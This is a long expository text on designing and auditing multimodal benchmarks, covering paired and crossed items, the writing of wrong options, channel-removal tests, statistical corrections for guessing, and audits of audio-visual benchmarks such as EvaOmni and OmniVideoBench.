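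Many questions in VQA, a large 2015 set of questions about images, were easy to answer without looking. Yash Goyal and colleagues reported in 2017 that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that "yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". The question writers could see the photographs, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. To build VQA v2, Goyal's group showed annotators an existing question with 24 photographs similar to the original. The annotators chose a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.

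Scoring yes/no questions in pairs can distinguish a model that ignores the picture from one that guesses, which scoring them individually can't. Suppose two items share a sound and a question but have different pictures, and the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that uses only the sound receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and gets exactly one item right. It scores 50% on individual items, but 0% on pairs if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Random guessing also scores 50% on items, but it scores 25% on pairs (0.5 × 0.5).

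The score of zero assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but many models choose their words partly at random. A model that answers "yes" with probability p, regardless of the picture, gets p(1 − p) of pairs right, which is 25% when p is one half. Testers should turn this randomness off where they can. They should also keep the options in the same order in both items, since reordering them changes the shared input.

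A model that solves 60% of pairs and uses only the sound on the rest gets 80% of items right (60% plus half of 40%). A model that also gets 80% of items right but whose errors are unrelated solves 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8). In general, if the share of correct items is I, the share of solved pairs lies between 2I − 1 and I. A result at the bottom of that range means that the model almost never gets both items of a pair wrong, as happens when it gives the same answer to both.

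With four options, random guessing gets both items of a pair right 6.25% of the time. But a model that ignores the picture can get half the items right if the sound narrows the options down to the pair's two answers. So 50% is a more useful baseline for item accuracy than the 25% chance level.

Pairing each question with two pictures improved VQA but didn't remove its regularities. A model that reads only the question still scored about 44% on VQA v2, and such a model could score up to 50% even with perfect pairing. Dancette and colleagues also found their rules about rackets and game controllers in VQA v2. Pairing doesn't block these rules because they use the picture as well as the question.

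For VQA-CP, released in 2018, Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues divided the existing questions again so that the common answers to each kind of question differed between the training data and the test. A model that had learned to say "tennis" would often be wrong. But in 2020 Damien Teney and colleagues pointed out that some methods had improved their scores by exploiting the way the new division was made. If answers that are common in training are rare in the test, a model can raise its score by avoiding them, without making better use of the picture.

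Several later benchmarks have used counterparts in other ways. In NLVR2, from 2019, a model must judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The writers saw four pairs and had to write a sentence that was true of two and false of the other two. Every sentence therefore appears with both answers, so reading it alone doesn't help. The photographs had no similar control, and two of the benchmark's creators, Alane Suhr and Yoav Artzi, later found that some bias in the photographs was likely.

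POPE, from 2023, keeps the picture the same and varies the question, asking about objects that are in the photograph and objects that aren't. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets 50%. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork where there is a plate. This directly tests whether a model relies on which objects usually appear together. The test also depends on every object being labelled correctly. RePOPE, a 2025 re-annotation, found many errors, especially among the "yes" answers, and correcting them changed the ranking of models.

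### Crossing sounds with pictures

As NLVR2 shows, a pair blocks only the input that its two items share. To block both sound and picture, a builder can take two sounds and two pictures and use all four combinations. The earlier example of a voice naming the colour of a lamp is already such a crossing:

| | Red lamp | Green lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Voice says "red" | voice is right | voice is wrong |
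| Voice says "green" | voice is wrong | voice is right |

Each sound's row contains one answer of each kind, and so does each picture's column. A model that uses only the sound is right once per row, and one that uses only the picture is right once per column, so either gets exactly two of the four items. Random guessing gets all four right about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). A model that scores the two channels separately and adds the scores can get three of the four right, but never all of them.

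Using all four combinations isn't enough, because the pattern of answers matters too. For example, Facebook researchers built Hateful Memes, a 2020 set of captioned pictures, by taking hateful memes and replacing the picture or the caption to make them harmless. They called these harmless counterparts benign confounders. One mild example has the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk, and replacing the skunk with roses makes it a compliment. An original and its two counterparts make one hateful meme and two harmless ones, so a model that always answers "harmless" gets two out of three right.

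A fourth combination, with both the picture and the caption replaced, would usually be harmless too, because two harmless replacements are unlikely to be hateful together. Three of the four memes would then be harmless, which would raise the score for always answering "harmless" to 75%. This is the AND pattern from the alarm example, in which one combination differs from the other three. The builders used other means to balance the whole test, so that about half of its memes were hateful. The best entry in the accompanying competition reached about 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for people.

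Some audio-visual tests vary only the sound or only the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Segmentation Models Truly Segment Sounding Objects?* (2025) tests models that mark the part of the picture producing the sound. Its benchmark, AVSBench-Robust, pairs each video with its original soundtrack and with three that don't fit, including silence and background noise. If a model marks a guitar whichever soundtrack is playing, it is ignoring the sound. But a model can tell from silence alone that it should mark nothing, so the silent version doesn't test whether it can match a sound to an object. A test that fully crossed sounds with pictures would also need a second picture in which the guitar is silent and something else is playing.

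Combining recordings can also introduce flaws, such as a new soundtrack that is out of sync with people's lips or has a different background hiss. If only the mismatched versions have these flaws, a model can learn to detect the editing.

### Wrong options from the same video

In a multiple-choice item, the options are part of the question text, so a model can compare them without seeing or hearing anything. *OmniVideoBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 items about 628 videos, has unusually detailed rules for writing options. All wrong options must appear in the video, be relevant to the question, and match the correct option in length, tone and style. The question must also leave out details, such as someone's clothing or exact words, if the answer is unique without them. Questions average 15 words and answers five.

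One of its rules concerns meaning. The builders divide each option into units of meaning and count how many units belong to one option but not the other:

d(option i, option j) = |Sᵢ △ Sⱼ|

S is the set of units in an option, and △ keeps the units found in only one of the two sets. The distance must be the same for every pair of options.

Suppose the correct option is "a man waves a red flag", and the writer makes each wrong option by changing one part: a woman waves a red flag, a man waves a blue flag, a man drops a red flag. Each wrong option is at distance 2 from the correct one, because one part was removed and another added, but the wrong options are at distance 4 from each other. "Man", "waves" and "red" each appear in three of the four options, so anyone can find the answer by choosing the option that combines the most common parts.

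The writer could instead use "a man waves a red flag", "a man drops a blue flag", "a woman drops a red flag" and "a woman waves a blue flag". Now every distance is 4 and every part appears twice. But any two parts identify the option. If all three are visible, the picture alone gives the answer, and splitting them between sound and picture doesn't help because one channel would still have two. Crossing one visible fact with one audible fact is safer for an audio-visual item, as in the invented item about the cook and the tongs. The distances between that item's options aren't all equal, which breaks the rule, but no option stands out.

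Even benchmark builders with good rules find them hard to follow. An example at the start of the OmniVideoBench paper asks what a young man would do if somebody named Steven didn't stop him. Three options are about cookies: telling their secret, getting some, and admitting to having eaten one. The correct answer, giving his girlfriend a surprise, is easy to spot as the odd one out. Another item from the benchmark, reprinted by Hu and colleagues, asks why a video evokes peace and prosperity. One option mentions only the song and another only the picture, while the correct option says the song's meaning matches the visuals. Anyone who knows the benchmark is about combining sound and picture can guess that answer.

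Hu and colleagues require the wrong options in EvaOmni to be relevant and to draw on both sights and sounds in the video, so that one channel shouldn't be enough to identify the correct option. This is the most important rule for an anchor-and-target item, where a wrong phrase is useful only if somebody in the clip says it.

### Choosing the videos

Some leaks are easier to prevent before anyone writes a question, as EvaOmni does by excluding subtitled videos. OmniVideoBench limits the number of news videos and documentaries because their narration often covers nearly everything on screen. WorldSense takes the opposite approach and favors videos with strong audio-visual correlation.

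Hu and colleagues also excluded repetitive videos, such as one person doing the same thing throughout, because they contain too few events to provide plausible wrong options. OmniVideoBench excludes questions that depend on tiny, blurred objects or on events that last only an instant. A model might fail such a question because it never received the relevant frame, in which case the error would not be evidence about its reasoning.

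These rules have drawbacks. EvaOmni's limit on upload dates becomes less useful with every new model, since a model trained in 2026 may have learned from videos uploaded in 2025. Excluding subtitles makes it easier to test listening, but many real videos have them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to subtitled videos, much longer ones, or scenes where little happens.

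### Answers without options

Removing the answer options takes away the hints they give, and Hu and colleagues' results for EvaOmni suggest how much those hints help. MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi, scored 56.8% with options. Without them, it scored 45.0% when graded by one judge model and 37.7% when graded by the other. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash fell from 58.2% to 48.9% or 43.8%, depending on the judge. Across both models and judges, scores dropped by 9 to 19 points. Some of the drop may also come from judges rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording.

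Lin and colleagues reduce this last problem by requiring a number as the answer to every open-ended question. A judge model still marks the answers, but it has little to interpret. Builders can then ask only open-ended questions that have numerical answers, and small numbers are easy to guess. A model asked how many Tuesdays fall in a three-week holiday need only choose between three and four. It would not guess 16.24 kg, the answer to an item that asks it to apply a fishing tournament's scoring rules to a new list of catches.

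A model can sometimes answer even an open-ended question from one channel. In the exercise item, for example, every number the narrator recommends may belong in the total, so a model might be able to find the answer just by listening.

### People and models as writers

People wrote the questions in EvaOmni and OmniVideoBench, but models wrote those in AURA and in OmniReasoningBench, which comes from OmniQA. Galougah, Raj and colleagues (2025) generated more than 1,600 items for *AURA* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Separate programs described the picture, described the sounds and transcribed the speech. GPT-4o then received this text, an example, and instructions for one of six kinds of question. It returned the question, the options, the answer and a model explanation.

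| Benchmark | Items | Writer | What the writer worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaOmni | 1,027 | Five doctoral students | The videos |
| OmniVideoBench | 1,000 | Human annotators | The videos |
| OmniReasoningBench | 1,150 | A Qwen model | Separate timestamped descriptions of sound and picture |
| AURA | Over 1,600 | GPT-4o | Descriptions of picture and sound, and transcripts |

Writing questions by hand is slow, and many of them are discarded. Each of EvaOmni's five writers had their items checked by the other four, and about 78% passed. Two more people reviewed each disputed item and discarded it if either objected. About 82% of all items survived, so most of the disputed ones were lost. The OmniVideoBench annotators wrote about 2,500 items and kept 1,000. They had tried to make every question depend on both channels, but Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer about 1,000 of the 2,500 from one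 channel alone.

Having models write the questions is far cheaper than having people write them. Besides its benchmark, OmniQA produced over 112,000 training examples, and people validated nearly 19,000 more. A program can also enforce structure more consistently than people can, such as by requiring every chain to include a timestamped clue from each channel. JointAVBench, by Jianghan Chao and colleagues, also generates its questions automatically. According to Hu and colleagues, it checks the questions for dependency and logic, and then people review them. Yet Lin and colleagues found that a model without sound could answer 60% of JointAVBench's questions.

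These programs have a weakness because the writing model works from text. Anything missing from the descriptions can't become a question, and a mistake in them can become the reference answer. Separate lists of sights and sounds also make it easy to join one fact from each with "and", as in the frogfish item. The wording can also be a problem. The exercise question is about 80 words long, including instructions to look for the numbers "in the audio commentary" and on how to count single-leg exercises. A question from Daily-Omni, which Galougah and colleagues class as semi-automatic, asks why someone had to review documents before operating machinery. The correct option, "To complete classroom requirements stated in the audio", is the only one that mentions the audio.

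OmniVideoBench gives another reason to prefer questions written by people, because automatically generated questions can be no harder than the annotating model can manage. OmniQA suggests that this limit isn't strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the videos for OmniReasoningBench but scores only 52.5% on it. Describing short events one at a time is easier than finding the relevant ones in a whole video, so a program can build a question that its own models can't answer from the video. Wrong reference answers may also account for some of Gemini's lost points.

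On AURA, some models reached up to 92% accuracy on some tasks, but their explanations scored below 45%. Galougah and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed logic, but questions that can be answered from one channel would produce the same pattern. One question asks which instrument an expert is playing. A model correctly answered that it was a piano and explained that it could see black and white keys. The researchers object that this explanation ignores the player's skill, but it is a good reason for the answer and suggests that the question didn't require the sound.

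### From a flawed draft to a finished item

In an invented clip, a woman sticks labels on four parcels: first a red one, then a blue, a green and a white. Each time, a colleague off camera calls out a town: York, Bath, Leeds, then Hull. A price list on the wall shows the postage as £9 to Bath, £5 to Hull, £4 to Leeds and £6 to York.

A first draft might be: "The colleague says 'York' as the woman labels the red parcel. How much does it cost to send it there?" The options are £6, £9, nothing, and £250 including insurance. The question already names the town, so the model can read the price off the wall without any sound, even though the evidence chain appears to require both a spoken town and a visible price. Two of the options are absurd, and one of those is also much longer than the rest.

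The repaired question is "How much does it cost to send the red parcel?", with the options £4, £5, £6 and £9. The model has to see when the woman labels the red parcel, hear which town the colleague calls out at that moment, and find that town on the list. The sound gives four towns but no prices, and the picture shows four prices without connecting them to the parcels, so either channel alone leaves all four options open.

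The builder still has to check the recording. The towns on the labels must be illegible, or the picture alone will be enough to answer the question. The price list must be legible even after the software shrinks the frames. The list also shouldn't follow the order in which the colleague calls out the towns, because a model could then match the first parcel with the first price. The list in this clip is alphabetical, which avoids that problem.

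To block both channels more firmly, the builder films the scene again with the blue parcel first and the red one second, and records the colleague again with Bath before York. The four combinations give these answers:

| | Red parcel first | Blue parcel first |
|---|---|---|
| "York", then "Bath" | £6 | £9 |
| "Bath", then "York" | £9 | £6 |

A model with only one channel now gets at most two of the four versions right, even if it has learned that the answer is always £6 or £9. The colleague is off camera, so the sound doesn't have to match any lip movements, but the calls must come at the same times in both recordings. All four versions should go through the same editing, including the two that could have used their original sound.

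Removing the answer options would add little here, because a model without sound could still choose among the four prices on the wall. Asking for the total postage of the red and blue parcels would defeat the purpose of the crossing, even though the question looks harder, because the total is £15 in all four versions.

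## Testing the questions with a channel removed

Even a carefully written test item may contain a shortcut that its writers missed. Testers usually look for shortcuts with a channel-removal test, which runs the model with some of its inputs missing. They run each item with the question alone, with the question and the sound, with the question and the picture, and with all three, then compare the scores with chance. The answer options are part of the question, so they stay in every run.

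The two versions of the parcel question would give very different results. The table shows the average score of a model that uses everything it receives and guesses among the options it can't rule out.

| Input | First draft | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50% | 25% |
| Question and sound | 50% | 25% |
| Question and picture | 100% | 25% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

The absurd options in the first draft let a model score 50% from the question alone, and adding the picture raises the score to 100% because it shows the price list on the wall. Someone who withheld only the picture would notice the absurd options but miss the larger fault that the model can answer without the sound.

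### Comparing a score with chance

A guesser's score on a benchmark of n four-option items won't be exactly 25%. Its standard error, the typical distance from 25%, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), which is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 items and 4.3 for 100. So a guesser will usually stay below 28% on the larger set but can easily reach 33% on the smaller one. Testers who break their results down by question type often have 100 items or fewer in each group.

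If a model scores a where chance is c, and it either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share of answers it knows is:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The formula is only a rough guide, because partial clues also raise a score. On the first parcel draft, the model scored 50% with the question alone, which gives k = 33% even though it had to guess every answer.

### Withhold, blank or shuffle

A tester can remove a picture by not sending it, or by replacing it with black frames or the picture from another item. Not sending it is the most direct way to find out whether the remaining inputs are enough. But some models may then refuse to answer, and a refusal scores lower than a guess.

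Blank inputs keep the usual format but can be unlike anything in the model's training data. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) avoid them in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* because models may react unpredictably. Replacing sound with silence can also suggest an answer, because a real video can be silent. If the question is who speaks after a door closes and one option is "nobody", silence supports that option.

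Madaan and colleagues prefer shuffling. Their recipe, for benchmarks with images and text, has four conditions:

1. The model gets the item's own image and question.
2. For the image-only score, it gets the item's own image with a question from another item.
3. For the text-only score, it gets the item's own question with an image from another item.
4. For the baseline, both the image and the question come from other items.

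The image and the question are then both normal, and only the connection between them is missing. The answer options stay with the item. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks the answer about a symbiotic relationship because it fits the image, even though the question is about something else.

If the options are kept and the correct one stands out, a model can choose it in all four conditions, which raises the baseline along with the other scores. Subtracting the baseline would hide this effect, so testers should also compare the baseline with the chance level for that number of options.

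Shuffling can also hide a leak by misleading the model. In the WorldSense item about the instrument on the right, a model can recognize the guzheng from the sound alone and answer correctly. If the tester adds a picture of a cello from another clip, a model that relies more on pictures will answer "cello", and the item will look as though it needs its own picture. A replacement picture that happens to show a guzheng can have the opposite effect, making the item look as though it doesn't need its own picture. Shuffling is good for learning which input a model relies on, but withholding an input is better for finding leaky items.

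Replacing the soundtrack with a transcript keeps the words but removes tone of voice and every other sound. Hu and colleagues tested MiMo-V2.5 this way on EvaOmni. The model scored 26.8% with the picture alone, 48.7% with the picture and an automatic transcript, and 56.8% with the picture and the actual soundtrack. The transcript provided about 22 of the 30 percentage points that the soundtrack added. The remaining eight may come from tone and non-speech sounds, or from errors in the transcript.

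### Shuffling 23 image benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues applied their recipe to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, using three sizes of Cambrian-1, an open image-and-text model. They took the majority vote of the three as the answer to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. But the vote hides any shortcut that only the largest model can use.

The text-only score was often far above the baseline. The difference was 35 points on AI2D (questions about school science diagrams), 26 points on GQA (questions about photographs), and 11 points on MMMU (a college-level benchmark). In one example, the model answered a question about the layers of the Earth even though the diagram it was given showed a brain.

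Only four benchmarks depended solely on the combination of image and question: POPE, MME, V\* and a set of object-recognition questions built on the COCO photographs. MME covers 14 perception tasks and, like POPE, asks yes/no questions with opposite answers about the same images. V\* tests whether models can find details in high-resolution images. But when the researchers looked at the COCO set's categories separately, the text-only score was well above chance on questions about where one object is relative to another.

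More surprisingly, models scored 41 points above the baseline on MMBench when they had the image but not the right question. Image-only scores were also high on several benchmarks designed to make models look at the picture, including TextVQA, SEED-Bench and MMMU-Pro. Madaan and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image shortcuts. This is plausible, since builders who check only for text shortcuts may miss the ones in images. But the researchers didn't compare the same items before and after repair, so some of the image shortcuts may have been there all along.

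An image-only shortcut often comes from the incorrect answer options. If a photograph shows a dog and the options are a dog, a bus, a lamp and a pear, the question isn't needed to pick the dog. If all four are in the photograph, the question has to specify which one is meant. An audio-visual item can have the same fault when only the correct option appears in the clip. A tester could check for this by replacing the question while keeping the sound, picture and options. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report such a test.

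### Telling the model that the picture is missing

Models often answer questions about pictures they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without including the images. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. On average, every model they tested confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time.

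Because of this behaviour, testers can withhold a picture in two ways. In what Asadi and colleagues call mirage mode, the usual prompt still refers to an image, but none is supplied. In guess mode, testers tell the model that the image "has been removed for this question" and ask for its best guess. Builders often use guess mode to find questions that don't need the picture.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks compared: MicroVQA, which uses microscope images; MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark; and MMMU-Pro. Within MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in guess mode in five, and the same in both modes in two.

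Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model in mirage mode uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism and did not observe it. The comparison covers one model, and the guess prompt also asked for a written reason, so the instruction to guess wasn't the only change. Whatever the cause, running both versions and flagging any item that a model solves reliably in either one will catch more leaks than guess mode alone.

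Hu and colleagues used something close to guess mode for their question-only runs. They told the model in the prompt that it had no access to any video or audio and should use general knowledge and reasoning. If their models behave like GPT-5.1, the question-only scores in their audit are too low.

Smaller details of the prompt matter too. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suggest that models have learned the patterns of these datasets, and perhaps some of the test items, from public data. Their prompts also required the model to select exactly one answer, which discourages refusals. Ideally, the runs differ only in the missing input, but this isn't always possible. Asadi and colleagues lowered the reasoning setting for OpenAI's model when they withheld images, because at the highest setting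 it sometimes never finished. They report that the lower setting made no significant difference on the datasets they checked.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues report a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They calculated it for four models on six benchmarks, two of which use video frames. Each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy without images, averaged over the benchmarks. The average score across models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and was highest on the medical ones.

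These percentages make the benchmarks look worse than they are, because the score doesn't correct for guessing. One of the six, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%, has a mirage score of 71% (50 ÷ 70) even though it has found no shortcut. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing avoids this.

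Correcting for guessing can make a large difference even when questions have four options. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (47.9%) without images, compared with 76.0% with them. Its score without images was therefore 63% of its score with them, but this falls to 45% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score. That is still high for a benchmark whose builders had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

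Asadi and colleagues also write that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Some counts from the runs for B-Clean, their procedure for removing weak questions, don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) without images, and the images added 37 points. The broader finding is better supported, since all three models in those runs scored well above chance without images on all three benchmarks.

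### Two audits of audio-visual benchmarks

Lin and colleagues tested earlier audio-visual benchmarks by giving Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, the questions and pictures without the sound. They compared it with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also received the sound.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-Plus without sound | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with everything |
|---|---|---|
| WorldSense | 57.85% | 62.8% |
| Daily-Omni | 68.76% | 84.6% |
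| OmniVideoBench | 44.90% | 53.8% |
| JointAVBench | 60.43% | 74.1% |

On WorldSense, the model with sound was only five points ahead. But the scores with and without sound come from different models, so the gap also includes any difference in how well the two models understand pictures. Lin and colleagues ran both models without sound only on their own questions about events in a video. There, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 17.2% on multiple-choice items and 8.7% on open-ended ones, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 14.9% and 6.9%. Qwen3.5-Plus was thus about two points better from the picture alone, which makes sound look slightly less useful than it is. The published figures don't show whether the same is true of the other four benchmarks. Running one omni-modal model in every condition would avoid the problem.

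Hu and colleagues used a stricter count. For each kind of input, they ran two models twice and counted an item only if all four answers were right. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash for the question alone, Qwen3-Omni and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 for the sound, and Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-VL for the picture. The first two columns of figures show the share of items that each model got right in both runs.

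| Benchmark | Input besides the question | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | None | 38.6% | 45.1% | 28.4% |
| | Sound | 30.2% | 57.9% | 25.6% |
| | Picture | 41.2% | 45.2% | 29.4% |
| WorldSense | None | 24.5% | 24.7% | 14.4% |
| | Sound | 20.7% | 46.0% | 14.2% |
| | Picture | 25.5% | 39.8% | 15.7% |
| OmniVideoBench | None | 25.8% | 29.2% | 16.0% |
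| | Sound | 13.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| | Picture | 22.8% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| EvaOmni | None | 3.8% | 9.7% | 1.8% |
| | Sound | 3.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| | Picture | 7.3% | 12.1% | 3.6% |

For WorldSense without sound, one audit gives 57.85% and the other 15.7%. Both can be right, because they count different things.

Part of the difference is luck. Corrected for guessing, the single-run score implies that Qwen3.5-Plus could work out about 44% of the WorldSense answers from the picture and question. Luck adds less when a model has to be right twice. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest afresh each time, it gets k + (1 − k)/16 right in both runs. By this formula, the better of Hu and colleagues' two models could work out about 36%. After this correction, the 18-point difference in raw scores shrinks to eight points, which could easily be due to Qwen3.5-Plus being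 the stronger model. The same calculation gives 58% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 42% for Hu and colleagues' model on Daily-Omni, and 27% and 22% on OmniVideoBench.

This calculation assumes that a model makes a new guess each time. If it repeats its first guess, a second run doesn't filter out any lucky guesses, and the 36% for WorldSense falls to 20%. Repeated runs of one model are therefore less useful than they look, especially when the tester has turned off the randomness in the model's answers.

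The rest of the drop, from 39.8% to 15.7%, comes from requiring a second model to answer the same items correctly. That model got only 25.5% right in both runs, and the combined figure cannot be higher than the weaker model's. Adding an even weaker model would therefore make WorldSense look better, even with the same questions.

The best single model's score, corrected for guessing, shows how well a model could do on a benchmark without the audio. Benchmark builders deciding what to rewrite first can start with the items that every model gets right every time. Four independent guesses on four-option questions would all be right only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴), so luck explains few of these items.

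### Leaks in the other runs

Lin and colleagues' audit of the earlier benchmarks removed only the sound. The second audit also tested models with the sound alone, and Qwen3-Omni did better this way than either model did with the picture alone. It answered 57.9% of Daily-Omni and 46.0% of WorldSense correctly in both of its sound-only runs. One WorldSense item asks whether McMahon will return to WWE, the wrestling company, and a voice on the soundtrack says no. A test that removes only the sound can't show that a question like this is answerable from the sound alone.

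The question-only runs matter because the question is also part of every other run. On Daily-Omni, the four-run count was 28.4% with the question alone and 29.4% with the picture added. Perhaps almost all of the "picture-only" items can be answered without the picture too. In one of them, a presenter stresses the "(CH₃COO)₃" in a chemical formula, and the model has to say why. The correct option links this part of the formula to the prefix "triacetoxy" in the compound's name, which a model can work out from chemistry alone.

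Hu and colleagues used stronger models for the question-only runs, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure what the picture adds. Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3.8-Flash might need only the question to answer an item that Qwen3-VL can't answer even with the picture. If every run used the same models, a tester could sort each item by the smallest set of inputs enough to answer it.

Some questions are worded as if they need the audio but can be answered without it. One question in OmniVideoBench is why a laughter sound effect plays at the beginning of a video. The options are that a girl's hair is scorched on the left, on the right or all over, or that her clothes are scorched. The sound is already identified in the question, so the model only needs to look at her hair to answer.

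### Averaging forty answers

A tester can use the share of correct answers to each question rather than require every answer to be right. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this for 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks. They gave only the text of each item to five models from different companies and collected eight answers per model, or 40 per item. They removed yes/no items if more than 80% of the answers were correct, and other items if more than 50% were.

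This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, the highest of the 18 benchmarks, and 51.2% on MMMU. AI2D also had a large text-only advantage in Madaan and colleagues' study, which used other models and shuffled the images instead of withholding them. Because two such different methods agree, the text-only shortcut in AI2D is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

If all 40 answers were independent, lucky guesses would rarely cause an item to be removed. With four options, the chance of guessing more than 20 of the 40 correctly is less than one in a thousand. But if each model guesses once and then repeats its answer, there are only five independent guesses, and the chance that three or more are right is about 10%. The number of models therefore matters more than the number of answers from each.

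Averaging also misses some items that can be answered without the image. Suppose one of the five models always answers a four-option item correctly without the image, and the other four guess. The average is 40% ((1 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 5), so the item stays. The five models included GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are smaller, cheaper models in their families. Larger models could probably answer more items without the image, so 40.7% likely underestimates how much can be solved from text alone.

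### Benchmarks that pass

OmniReasoningBench and EvaOmni both do much better in these tests than the benchmarks they criticise. On Lin and colleagues' open-ended questions about events in a video, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 46.9% with both sound and picture, 12.3% with only the sound and 9.1% with only the picture. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored 53.3%, 20.5% and 19.7%, in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus showed the same pattern.

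Some of this gap may come from how the items were selected. OmniQA, the program that wrote them, tested each candidate item with the question alone, with the sound added, with the picture added, and with both. It kept an item only if the answer was right with both and wrong in the other three runs. If a model guessed at random among four options every time, about one item in ten would still pass (0.25 × 0.75³ = 10.5%). On those items, the model would score 100% with both channels and zero in the other runs, so it would appear to need both. If it were run again on the same items, it would score about 25% in all four conditions.

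A removal test on a screened benchmark should therefore use new runs and, if possible, models unrelated to those used for screening. The open-ended results are the most convincing because guessing a number is hard. Lucky selection is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 46.9% to about 10%.

These removal runs cover only the 750 questions about events in the video. The other 400 items add a table, diagram or situation that stays in place when the tester removes sound or picture. On the video-event questions, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered 50.8% of the multiple-choice items and 35.3% of the open-ended ones correctly without sound. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored highest overall, got 72.0% and 58.0% with both sound and picture. About a third of these open-ended items evidently don't need the sound, although Lin and colleagues describe audio and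 visual evidence as indispensable throughout the benchmark.

EvaOmni's low figures in the second audit have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni to look for shortcuts in its questions, and had revised those the models could reliably answer and justify. They then used Gemini for the question-only audit and Qwen3-Omni for the sound-only and picture-only audits. The other three benchmarks hadn't been screened this way, so the comparison favours EvaOmni.

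Qwen3-Omni is also a poor choice for testing EvaOmni because it scores only 25.2% with full input, about what guessing among four options would give. When a model fails an item with full input, its failure with partial input doesn't show that the missing channel was necessary. Some scores are too low to be explained by guessing alone, such as Qwen3-VL's 8.5% in a separate picture-only run. Wrong options taken from the video may have misled Qwen3-VL, or it may have failed to answer in the required format, which also included the times of its evidence.

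MiMo-V2.5 provides a better test because it played no part in the screening and scored 56.8% with both channels. It scored 30.0% with only the sound and 26.8% with only the picture, which is close to chance if the items have four options. These scores are far higher than the 1.0% and 3.6% in the audit, but they are stronger evidence that EvaOmni has few single-channel shortcuts, because this model can answer many of the questions with both channels.

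Passing a removal test shows only that the models tested, with the prompts used, did not find a shortcut. Later models may find one. When Madaan and colleagues compared model sizes on MMMU, the largest Cambrian model beat the smaller ones with the full input, with only the text, and with only the image. On POPE, which uses paired questions, a larger model gained no such advantage. Builders who rely on removal tests have to repeat them whenever a stronger model comes out. They have less to recheck if they pair items so that a single input can't settle the answer.

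## Finding learnable patterns and removing weak questions

A channel-removal test measures what a model can already answer with part of the input missing, not what it would learn to answer after training on similar questions. For example, the usual answer to VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", but a model has no particular reason to favour that answer until it has trained on similar questions.

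Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other indoor scenes, then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Testing the original model without video would not have revealed how much training could raise its score without the video.

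### The Test-set Stress-Test

Most benchmarks come with test questions only, so a builder usually has nothing else to train on. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test questions themselves, but never score a model on a question it trained on. Their Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small open language model.
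3. Have the trained model answer the questions in the remaining fold, again from the text alone.
4. Start again from the original model and leave out a different fold, until every question has a score.
5. Give the same questions to the original model and subtract its scores.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close. The result for a question x is its bias score, s(x). The original model's score is called zero-shot, because that model saw no examples first, and the difference is:

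Δs(x) = s(x) − s_zero-shot(x)

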